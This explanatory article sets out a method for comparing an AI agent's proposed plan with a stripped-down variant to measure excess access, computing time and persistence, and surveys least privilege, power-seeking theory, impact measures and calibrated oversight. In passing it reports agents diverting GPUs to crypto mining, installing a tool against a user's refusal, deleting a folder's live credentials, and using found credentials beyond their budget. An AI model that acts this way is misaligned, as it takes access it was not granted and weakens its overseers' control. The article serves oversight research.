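# Checking AI plans against stripped-down versions that leave out side benefits to the agent

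## What the comparison is and what it is meant to catch

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, querying databases or calling other software. Before it acts, it can set out a plan that lists its proposed steps and the permissions and resources they require. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, reviews the plan and can reject it. Much of this review is aimed at outright harm, such as deleted files or leaked data. Comparing the plan with a stripped-down version of itself can catch a less conspicuous problem, in which the plan does its job well but also leaves the agent with more access, computing power or influence than the job needed. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an agent in training diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, though it had not been prompted to and no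 task required it. Ordinary cases are less striking, and an overseer could approve them much more easily.

Suppose a company asks an agent to produce a sales report every Monday. The agent's plan requests read access to the whole data warehouse (the company's central store of records), a credential that never expires, a scheduled job under the agent's own account, and 40 machine-hours of computing per report. This plan would produce a correct report on time. So would a plan in which the agent reads a single table, uses 2 machine-hours per report, and has a credential that expires after an hour, while the company's own scheduler starts the run each Monday and issues a new credential.

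| | Proposed plan | Stripped-down plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whole warehouse | Sales table | Every other table |
| Credential | Never expires | One hour | Access between runs and after the last one |
| Scheduling | Job under the agent's account | Company's scheduler | A recurring process that the agent controls |
| Computing | 40 compute-hours | 2 compute-hours | 38 compute-hours |

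### The check, stated formally

The *task value* of a plan, V, is how well it achieves what the user asked for, as measured by tests or judgement. Its *side benefit*, B, is whatever resources, access, persistence or influence the plan leaves with the agent, whether or not the task needs them. The agent's proposal in the example is a *bundled plan* because it delivers real task value together with side benefits that the task does not need.

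Write p for the proposed plan, Q for the set of plans that could take its place (p included), and ε for the tolerance, the amount of task value the overseer is willing to give up. The *minimal variant* m is then

m = the plan q in Q with the lowest B(q), among those with V(q) ≥ V(p) − ε

and the *excess* is B(p) − B(m). The proposed plan always meets its own condition, so the excess cannot fall below zero. For computing time alone it is 40 − 2 = 38 compute-hours.

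The result depends heavily on ε. If ε is zero, even a tiny gain in task value keeps the entire bundle from counting as excess. For example, if an agent spends its 40 hours drawing a very slightly sharper chart, no leaner variant matches its plan, so the overseer finds no excess. If ε is as large as V(p), doing nothing qualifies as a variant and all of B counts as excess. A sensible tolerance for the sales report might accept a version that arrives at 9:10 instead of 9:00 but reject one with a wrong total. V also has to cover everything the user asked for. The company wants a report every Monday, so a variant that produces one report and stops has failed, however little access it used.

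Nobody can search all of Q, but the check still works fairly well without a full search. Any leaner plan that meets the condition gives a lower bound on the excess, because its B is at least as high as the true minimum. Finding one such plan is therefore enough to show that the agent requested too much, though failing to find one shows very little.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same logic to study how agents choose tools. It defines a tool choice as over-privileged if a tool with a lower privilege level would also do the task and the agent has not yet ruled it out. This is the check with V reduced to pass or fail and B reduced to a rank. In one example, a user asks about a calendar, and the agent can answer with either a tool that only reads calendars or a workspace-wide tool that also reaches the user's emails and files. Yang and colleagues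 built their test cases so that every tool was sufficient, then had two AI models and human experts confirm this. An overseer checking a real plan has no such guarantee and has to produce the alternative.

A reviewer could instead be asked to imagine the minimal variant without having it written out. In *SysAdmin*, a benchmark that puts models in charge of a Linux machine, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) define power-seeking as the gap between what an agent takes and the minimum its task needs. They had AI judges flag actions beyond that minimum, and found that the judges faced the same ambiguity as the agents about what a task requires and tended to flag too much. This is some reason to write out the minimal variant.

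Excess also differs from trespass. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an action as overeager when it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads a location they had marked as sensitive beforehand. If the company grants access to the whole warehouse, the agent does not trespass by reading all of it, but the excess is the same as before. A task may also need something the agent has no permission to touch. The excess is then zero, but the overseer should still say no.

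### Why reading the plan is not enough

The excess is hard to spot even in a careful reading of the proposal, because each request in the sales plan has a true and reasonable justification. Sales figures sometimes need joining to tables of returns or exchange rates, so the agent requests access to the warehouse. The report recurs, so the credential should not lapse and the job should start by itself. Queries fail now and then, and 40 hours leaves room to run them again. Without the stripped-down plan for comparison, nothing in the proposal shows the overseer that one table was enough.

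*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes the same difficulty in practice with its coding agent, Claude Code. When an agent oversteps while trying to help, there is no hostile reasoning to find, and the action looks like sensible problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic uses a second model to approve or block the agent's actions, and hides the agent's own messages from it because the agent could persuade the checker to make a bad decision. When the engineers put those messages and the tool outputs back in, the checker did worse on their set of real overeager actions, though the set held only 52. Human reviewers have a different weakness, which is that they stop paying close attention after enough permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, though many no doubt deserved approval.

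An agent can find plausible reasons to do something even after a user has explicitly refused it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose standing instructions told it to be resourceful. Its user had told it not to install a particular tool, but it installed it anyway. When asked about this later, the agent explained that the benefits were so high and the integration so clean that they surely invalidated the user's order.

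A minimal variant lets the overseer test such reasons. If the reason is that "the report may need exchange rates", anyone can run the report on the sales table alone and check whether the totals match.

### Least privilege

Computer security has had a version of this idea since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage a program can do when it goes wrong by accident. The principle also reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse, since fewer could have been responsible. They compare it to the military rule of "need-to-know".

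Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, fail-safe defaults, starts from no access and requires the designer to argue why a program should reach an object. Under the check, any excess likewise has to be justified. But Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against treating their principles as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should review it until the trouble is accounted for or turns out not to matter. A non-zero excess seems to call for the same kind of review.

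MITRE's *CWE-250*, the current catalogue entry for violations of least privilege, includes an example of a minimal variant, though it doesn't use that term. A phone app needs to know which US state its user is in, and its developer requests permission for precise location. The app could do the same thing with permission for approximate location. MITRE now also lists AI among the technologies where the weakness is often prevalent, and notes that designers of agents may use components with more privileges than the user intends.

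Side benefits include privileges, but also computing time, persistence and influence. Someone who installs an ordinary program can decide what it needs before it runs, whereas an agent usually works out its own method, so it both decides which permissions are necessary and requests them.

### Why more is useful for almost anything

An agent can request too much without wanting power. Money, computing time, access and continued operation help with nearly any goal, so even an agent with a dull goal has some reason to seek them. Steve Omohundro's standard example, in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess-playing robot. It cares only about chess, but more computing power would improve its play and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

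Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They measure an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A reward function gives each state a score and stands in for a goal. If each state's score is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect a score of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states can expect 2/3, because it picks the better one. With n states to choose from, the expected score is n/(n+1). Going from nine options to ten adds only 1/110, but if requesting the tenth has no downside for the agent, even that small gain is a reason to request it. This makes it less strange for an agent to request 40 compute-hours when 2 would do. Turner and colleagues also prove that in environments with certain symmetries,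 including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their definition of seeking power is also comparative, in that one action seeks more power than another.

These theorems describe optimal behaviour, and trained agents may not behave optimally. The main philosophical reply, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), goes further and separates the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The usefulness of a resource also doesn't settle how far an agent would go to get it. This seems right, and it means the general argument gives an overseer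 a reason to look for excess but no estimate of how much there will be.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no notion of power with this property can rank every pair of options an agent might face. An overseer should expect that B can't rank every pair either. In the sales example, the minimal variant is smaller on every line of the table, so nobody has to weigh one line against another. But to compare access to the whole warehouse for an hour with permanent access to one table, the overseer would have to weigh the amount of data against the duration.

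### Three causes of excess

One cause is convenience, since a broad request saves work and is less likely to fail halfway. For example, a credential that never expires doesn't need renewing. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent may choose whichever workable route seems easier, more flexible or more likely to succeed. In a case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent had to share some notes with a person the user hardly knew, and left the sharing setting at its default, "Full Access". That could also be a misreading of a vague request.

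The second cause is misjudged scope, where the agent is wrong about what the task covers or what the user would allow. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code received a casual request to tidy a folder and deleted everything in it, including the only copy of a live system's credentials. Information about scope clearly matters, since removing only the statement of what the user authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1%, though Qu and colleagues suspect that agents given the statement simply match its wording. Deleting a file doesn't benefit the agent, but an agent that misjudges the limits of a tidying job can also wrongly conclude that a sales report requires access to the whole data warehouse.

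The remaining cause is that the agent pursues the gain itself. It requests the warehouse for some purpose other than the report, or for no further purpose. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to isolate the second case by asking models how they would act in scenarios with no obvious task to complete, so that a preference for power cannot be a preference for finishing the job. Anthropic lists the model having a goal of its own among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous, but adds that it was not seeing this in practice. It also lists planted instructions in a file or web page, which can make an agent pursue a gain for an attacker.

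All of these would produce the same sales plan with the same excess, so the comparison can show that the agent requested too much but cannot by itself show why. Behaviour alone is often poor evidence of the reason. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes that a coding agent that deletes files without being told to may be following a different objective or may have misunderstood its instructions, and that the line between the two is blurred. The AI judge in *SysAdmin* flagged 51 task runs as power-seeking, but human reviewers considered 11 of them benign. Some of what looked like overreach by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occurred because the model treated a visible list of upcoming tasks as permission to start on them, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to hallucination. In *RSIGym* (2026), a research agent found credentials in its environment and used them to query about 14 models outside its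 allotted budget, and a log of those requests does not establish their purpose. Experiments designed to expose motives have the same problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that existing studies of self-preservation cannot yet distinguish a strategic motive from simpler patterns triggered by the test scenario.

The cause may not matter much when deciding on a single plan. Anthropic's answer to every cause on its list is to block the action. The company can grant one table for one hour without knowing why the agent requested the warehouse. The cause becomes important when someone has to decide whether to give the agent a clearer brief, retrain it or stop using it.

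## Comparing with doing nothing or with the least that does the task

The excess is the difference between the agent's proposal and a *baseline*, the other course of action that the overseer compares it with, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. Doing nothing is the obvious baseline, but it doesn't separate the access that a task needs from the access that it doesn't. An agent that never touched the sales data would have no credential, scheduled job or computing time, so everything in its plan would count as a gain, even though a sales report needs some access.

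Researchers ran into this problem in the late 2010s while designing *impact measures*. An impact measure is a number for how much an action changes the world, or what an agent can achieve in it, relative to a baseline. The agents in question learned by reinforcement, which means that they tried out actions and adjusted their behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room will probably not think to deduct points for a broken vase, and could never list everything else the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a deduction for change in general. At each step the agent receives

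task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures how far apart the two states are and β sets how much that matters.

Two of their examples are a vase and an omelette. An agent can cross the room without breaking the vase by taking a slightly longer route, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages depart from the baseline, and only the weight β distinguishes them. The reward for a shorter walk should be too small to outweigh the deduction for the vase, while the reward for the omelette should be large enough to outweigh the deduction for the eggs. A minimal variant would distinguish the two directly, because it includes the broken eggs but not the broken vase.

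### Three baselines and what each one rewards

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. The agent is then penalized for every change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. But the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent that. A sales agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop colleagues from entering new sales while it worked.

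The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But with this baseline, the agent is penalized for the good effects of its task. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized at every later step that the vase is intact. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. This is called *offsetting*. A sales agent would do the equivalent by delivering the report and then deleting it.

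But some offsetting is desirable. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so the agent should undo its own action and close the door. They distinguish undoing the goal of a task, such as saving the vase on the belt, from undoing something that was only a means to it. By this distinction, an agent that gives up its credential once the report is finished is offsetting in a desirable way. Reversing an old change can do severe harm, though, because people may have made decisions that rely on it, as Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*.

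The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that one step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase, at the moment it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this baseline also removes the reason to close the front door. The agent receives a penalty for the future broken vase when it opens the door, and closing it afterwards does not cancel that penalty.

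Looking only one step ahead can also make a serious action look trivial. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Suppose staying on is worth 1 per step and the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. The remedy is to simulate both futures several steps ahead, with the agent idle after the first step. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the wrong answer for any action that needs a follow-up. For instance, an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a simulation.

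Doing nothing may itself be unsafe. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent compared against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, stopping may be the worst option for an agent halfway through moving a database to a new server. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem and call for a new baseline that allows good offsetting but prevents bad offsetting.

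### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

An impact measure also has to define the distance d. One early idea was to use the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, but then any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every state the world could be in and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

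d(actual, baseline) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s in the set S. R(x; s) is 1 if the world is in state s, shrinks as more steps are needed to get there from x, and is 0 if s cannot be reached. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to one side.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task and can even be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

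PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives its task reward minus λ × PENALTY/SCALE. SCALE is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which turns the penalty into a proportion, and λ is a weight like β.

Relative reachability uses max(…, 0), so it counts only losses, whereas AUP uses the absolute value and counts gains as well. This difference is important for side benefits. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value because of shutdown. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off loses no options and keeps many that it would otherwise have lost, so a measure of losses alone would not penalise it. Such a measure would also miss a permanent credential, which destroys nothing and only adds to what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. This is a drawback for anyone worried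 about harm to other people, but it suits a check on what the agent gains, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops AUP partly as a way to keep agents from seeking power. However, penalising gains can also get in the way of desirable changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note, and an agent might keep its own score low by acting through a helper.

### Early results in gridworlds

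In the first experiments, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline could do worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible). In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents penalized using relative reachability or AUP's measure scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while an agent penalized using the discounted form of relative reachability, which also penalizes reversible changes, scored 0 with the inaction baseline.

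Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds. All of them avoided wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person, which an ordinary agent did. They differed in the other three worlds:

| Version | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise inaction, gains and losses) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with starting state | No | Yes | No |
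| AUP with inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP counting losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability (inaction, losses only) | No | No | Yes |

Turner and colleagues used 30 random auxiliary goals by default in these tests but found that five were enough, probably because most goals in a small world depend on the same things. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later applied AUP to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single random goal.

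In the 2019 experiments, reaching the goal square ended the episode, and with it the agent's chance to pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore as large as SCALE, and the agent's net reward for success was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. A penalty measured against doing nothing applies to the task itself as well as to anything the agent does beyond it.

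### The same plans against two baselines

Suppose an overseer applies AUP's penalty to the sales report, with three auxiliary goals and a score for how well the agent could pursue each one after each course of action. The numbers are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Doing nothing | Minimal variant | Bundled plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer other questions about sales | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Look up customers' details | 1 | 1 | 5 |
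| Run its own jobs next month | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The minimal variant has to read the sales table, which also helps with other questions about sales. The bundled plan adds the rest of the warehouse and a permanent credential. Against doing nothing, the penalties are

minimal variant: |4 − 2| + |1 − 1| + |1 − 1| = 2

bundled plan: |4 − 2| + |5 − 1| + |3 − 1| = 8

and against the minimal variant, the bundled plan scores

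|4 − 4| + |5 − 1| + |3 − 1| = 6

The 6 is the excess. The 8 also includes 2 points that the report requires, but the total doesn't show this split. A much larger job, such as an audit of every sale in ten years, might have a leanest possible plan that scores (10, 1, 1). Its penalty against doing nothing is also 8, but its excess is zero. For a job that needs no new access, the agent might propose a plan that scores (2, 4, 2). Its penalty is only 4, but all of it is excess. An overseer who rejected every plan with a penalty above 5 would block the audit and approve the second plan, whose gains are all unnecessary. No threshold could block the second plan and approve the audit, because the audit has the higher penalty.

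If both plans are compared with doing nothing, the overseer can subtract one penalty from the other to get the excess in the sales example (8 − 2 = 6), because every score there goes up or stays the same. The subtraction can fail when a score goes down. Suppose the only auxiliary goal depends on the agent's computing budget, which stands at 3 if the agent does nothing. The minimal variant uses some of it and leaves 1, while the bundled plan includes a top-up and leaves 5. Both penalties are 2, so the subtraction gives zero, although the bundled plan leaves the agent with 4 more than the minimal variant does. The overseer would need the minimal variant to do the subtraction anyway. Counting only losses would give zero for both plans in the sales example. To measure the excess, it makes sense to count only gains over the minimal variant, since a plan that leaves the agent with less has not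 taken too much.

This doesn't mean that AUP would train an agent badly. In the sales example, SCALE is 4, so the penalties become 0.5 for the minimal variant and 2 for the bundled plan. With a task reward of 1 for either plan and λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the minimal variant scores about 0.67, doing nothing scores 0 and the bundled plan scores −0.34. An agent that maximised this reward and had both plans available would choose the minimal variant. The overseer's position is different because the agent has usually submitted only one plan.

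Doing nothing is still the right baseline for deciding whether to do the task at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Comparing a plan with its minimal variant cannot replace the comparison with doing nothing, because the overseer may have to refuse even a plan with no excess. Somebody also has to write the minimal variant, whereas doing nothing is always available as a baseline.

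### Baselines that keep part of the task

Several methods fall between these two baselines. Turner and colleagues let the designer use the penalty of some mild action as SCALE. If the minimal variant served as that action, the bundled plan would score 8/2 = 4, meaning it has four times the minimal variant's impact. This is informative, but it is still a ratio of two distances from doing nothing. A 2020 approach by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein is closer to the check. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes it as putting the agent's assigned task first, then having the agent reduce side effects within a "slack", an allowed loss of task performance. The slack plays almost the same role as the tolerance ε.

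Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies ideas from insurance to agents that send emails, make payments and change databases. Each action has a "safe default", which keeps the same intent but uses as little outside authority as possible. The agent's toll for an action is the action's risk minus the default's risk. A contract fixes the default in advance so the operator cannot choose a more favorable one after seeing the toll. Fixing the baseline in advance is sensible for the check too, because an agent that wrote its own baseline could make almost any plan look minimal. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) builds a gate on this design. When the remaining risk budget cannot cover an action, the gate runs the default instead, such as a dry run that lists the changes to a file without making them.

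Chen's defaults include saving a draft instead of sending an email, and preparing a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. These defaults preserve the intent without producing the result. If the user wanted the email sent, saving a draft doesn't complete the task, and the toll covers the whole effect of sending the email, including any part the task required. Chen also says the toll is not unique, because it depends on the chosen default, among other things.

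### Setting the weight

Any penalty that an agent trades against its reward also needs a weight. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. The usual advice is to start high and lower the weight until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel point out that this assumes the agent changes gradually as the weight falls, from safe but useless to safe and useful, and only then to harmful. Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may skip the useful range.

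More recent work has found the same tension. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Among favours set up as traps, the penalty reduced harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those asking also fell by 7 points.

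The check avoids this particular problem because it has no such weight. The minimal variant must do the task to within ε, so doing nothing does not qualify if the tolerance is sensible.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

A method from May 2026 keeps a penalty of AUP's kind and adjusts the weight automatically. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) introduce Calibrated Collective Oversight, which chooses among several actions that an agent proposes. One of them, a₀, is a cautious baseline. The agent gives each action a a utility U(a). A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models or simple rules, also score each action, and q_i(a) is the score from overseer i. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action lies from its score for the baseline:

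Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

The system carries out the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). It then learns the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the result was, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss that the user will accept, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, one bad result raises λ by 0.285 and one clean result lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 clean results to cancel a bad one, which matches the target of one bad result in 20.

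The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After n steps the average loss equals α + (λ_n − λ₀)/(ηn), where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ_n the current one. If the weight cannot grow forever, the second term shrinks towards zero. Overman and Bayati show that there is a level, λ̄, above which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the system always picks the baseline. The baseline has no loss, so the weight then falls again. This gives

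average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. The extra term can be noticeable in short runs. If λ̄ − λ₀ were 3, with η = 0.3 and 300 steps, it would be 11/300, or 3.7 percentage points.

The result assumes that the baseline never causes a loss. At least one overseer must score every other action differently from the baseline, because no weight will rule out a harmful action that gets the same scores. The sets of situations and actions must be finite, and λ₀ cannot start far above λ̄. The system must also observe the loss after each step. Random errors in the observed loss, or a delay of bounded length, add terms that shrink with time, but persistent errors in one direction may not average out. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable labels are often scarce, and that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare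 catastrophes.

They tested the method on 300 coding tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from public software projects. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a low-effort patch in 1 to 4 turns as the baseline, a medium-effort patch in 5 to 8 turns and a high-effort patch in 9 to 12. The high-effort agent had a 50% chance of being secretly instructed to include a security flaw that looked like an ordinary coding choice. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch in ten calls, and each call included only four random files from the project as context.

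| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method controls the rate of bad patches well, and it continued to do so when Overman and Bayati raised the probability of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, 6.1% of the chosen patches were bad during that period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. However, the method gave up a lot of useful work. At the 5% target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than the low-effort patch alone, out of a gap of 17 points.

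Part of the reason may be the baseline. The low-effort agent was never told to plant a flaw, so its patches had no planted flaws and automatically met the assumption of a safe baseline. They also did much less of the task. If task value is the share of issues solved, the low-effort patch would count as a minimal variant of the high-effort one only with a tolerance of at least 17 points, more than half of what the high-effort agent achieved. The penalty therefore applies to any difference between the two patches that changes the overseers' scores, including a more complete fix. Because it uses absolute differences, it applies even when the overseers consider a patch cleaner than the baseline.

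A minimal variant of equal value would be the same high-effort fix without the flaw. When the agent had no secret instructions, the high-effort patch was already that variant, and the comparison could still count against it. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline, and at a 10% target the rate of bad patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%, which shows that the weight adapts to the baseline. They report no solve rates for that test, so we don't know how much useful work would be lost with each baseline.

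Their second experiment, on text adventure games with ethical choices, comes closer to measuring an excess. The loss is the number of ethical violations in the chosen action minus the smallest number in any available action, so the agent is not penalized for violations it could not avoid. But the smallest number can come from an action that does not advance the player's goal. To match the check, the minimum would have to be taken only over actions that serve the goal about as well as the chosen one.

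## Listing what the agent stands to gain

To compare two plans, an overseer has to score each plan's side benefit, B. The sales example has so far used invented scores for three auxiliary goals. In practice, "more access than it needs" is too vague to score, so the overseer has to break it into items on which two reviewers would roughly agree. Permissions are the easiest place to start, because large software companies publish tables of what each permission allows.

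### Ranked levels

The simplest score is a rank. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, give every tool one of five levels:

| Level | Name | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observe | Looks at metadata, such as folder names |
| 1 | Read | Opens the contents of particular items |
| 2 | Modify | Makes reversible local changes |
| 3 | Execute | Takes a single irreversible action |
| 4 | Bulk/Admin | Acts on many resources at once |

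A set of tools gets the level of its highest member, and the number of tools only breaks ties. This is enough to catch an agent that uses a bulk mailbox manager to check how many emails are unread. But the difference between two ranks isn't an amount. A plan at level 4 whose minimal variant is at level 1 is three levels too high, but those three steps may not be the same size. Ranks also ignore duration, so permission to read the sales table is at level 1 whether it lasts an hour or forever. And adding a second level-4 tool to a plan doesn't raise its level.

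Rating scales in real use can also give the same score to very different amounts of access. Microsoft rates almost every permission in Graph, the interface through which programs reach its customers' mail, files and user accounts, from 1 to 4. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of a program that has to list and create grants of access. Either of two permissions is enough, and Microsoft rates both at level 4, though one covers 355 operations and the other covers 11. Xu also generated tasks from Microsoft's tables and collected pairs of permission sets that were both sufficient for the task, where one set contained everything in the other and more. In each of the two main authorisation modes, both sets had the same level in about 61% of pairs, though the samples were small, at 100 and 72 pairs. An overseer who subtracted levels would find no excess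 in those pairs, even though the larger set grants more than the task needs.

A single scale also ranks different kinds of access in one order. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes restrictions on coding agents along three axes (network, files and system privileges) but tests them as cumulative levels, each adding restrictions to the one before. A plan that needs the open internet but access to hardly any files doesn't fit well on such a scale.

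### Ordering permissions by what they contain

Xu's own ordering does without levels. Write M(s) for the set of operations that permission s allows. Then

s ≤ t if every operation in M(s) is also in M(t)

For a plan with several permissions, the overseer combines their operations into one set. If the proposal's set contains the minimal variant's, the remaining operations are excess access, and the overseer can review them one by one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers an automatic check that compares two access policies. According to AWS's sample policies, it returns PASS if the new policy adds no access to the existing one and FAIL if it does. An overseer could enter the minimal variant's policy as the existing one and the proposal's as the new one. A FAIL would then show that there is excess access, but not how much.

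This ordering is *partial*, so some pairs have no order. Google offers one permission to view, edit and delete only the Drive files that someone uses with a particular app, and another to view and download all of a user's Drive files. Neither contains the other. Google classes the first as non-sensitive and the second as restricted, which is a reasonable judgement about risk but doesn't follow from the operations themselves.

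Counting operations doesn't settle such cases. In another of Xu's examples, an agent has to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. It could use the general BigQuery permission or a read-only permission for Google's whole cloud platform:

| | BigQuery permission | Read-only permission for the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 286 | 565 |
| Operations counted as changing something | 144 | 61 |
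| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The first reaches less and the second changes less. Xu scored pairs like this on four measures, the three in the table plus whether the permission reaches any administrative functions. Two of the measures ranked the permissions in opposite orders for 28.7% of Google pairs, and for 15.7% and 23.4% in Microsoft's two main modes. A task can therefore have several minimal permission sets, so the overseer should keep the measures on separate lines. People also find the minimum hard to identify. When two *FORTIS* researchers checked 200 of their own answers, they disagreed on seven, mostly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones was the minimum.

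Even a complete permission table leaves out how much each permission allows, how long it lasts, and what new access its use might bring. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a standard web permission can allow an agent to make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes temporary permissions that stay available after the step that justified them has ended, so an agent can have more access than it needs during a task as well as after it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with authorised calls that give the agent a resource or identity that was not in the system's record of authority when the call began. In the sales example, a query might return a link to a supplier's database, which nobody would have listed among the plan's permissions.

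### The authority vector

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, score each action on six dimensions, from 0 to 1:

- **Writing:** changes to files, records or other state
- **Execution:** running code
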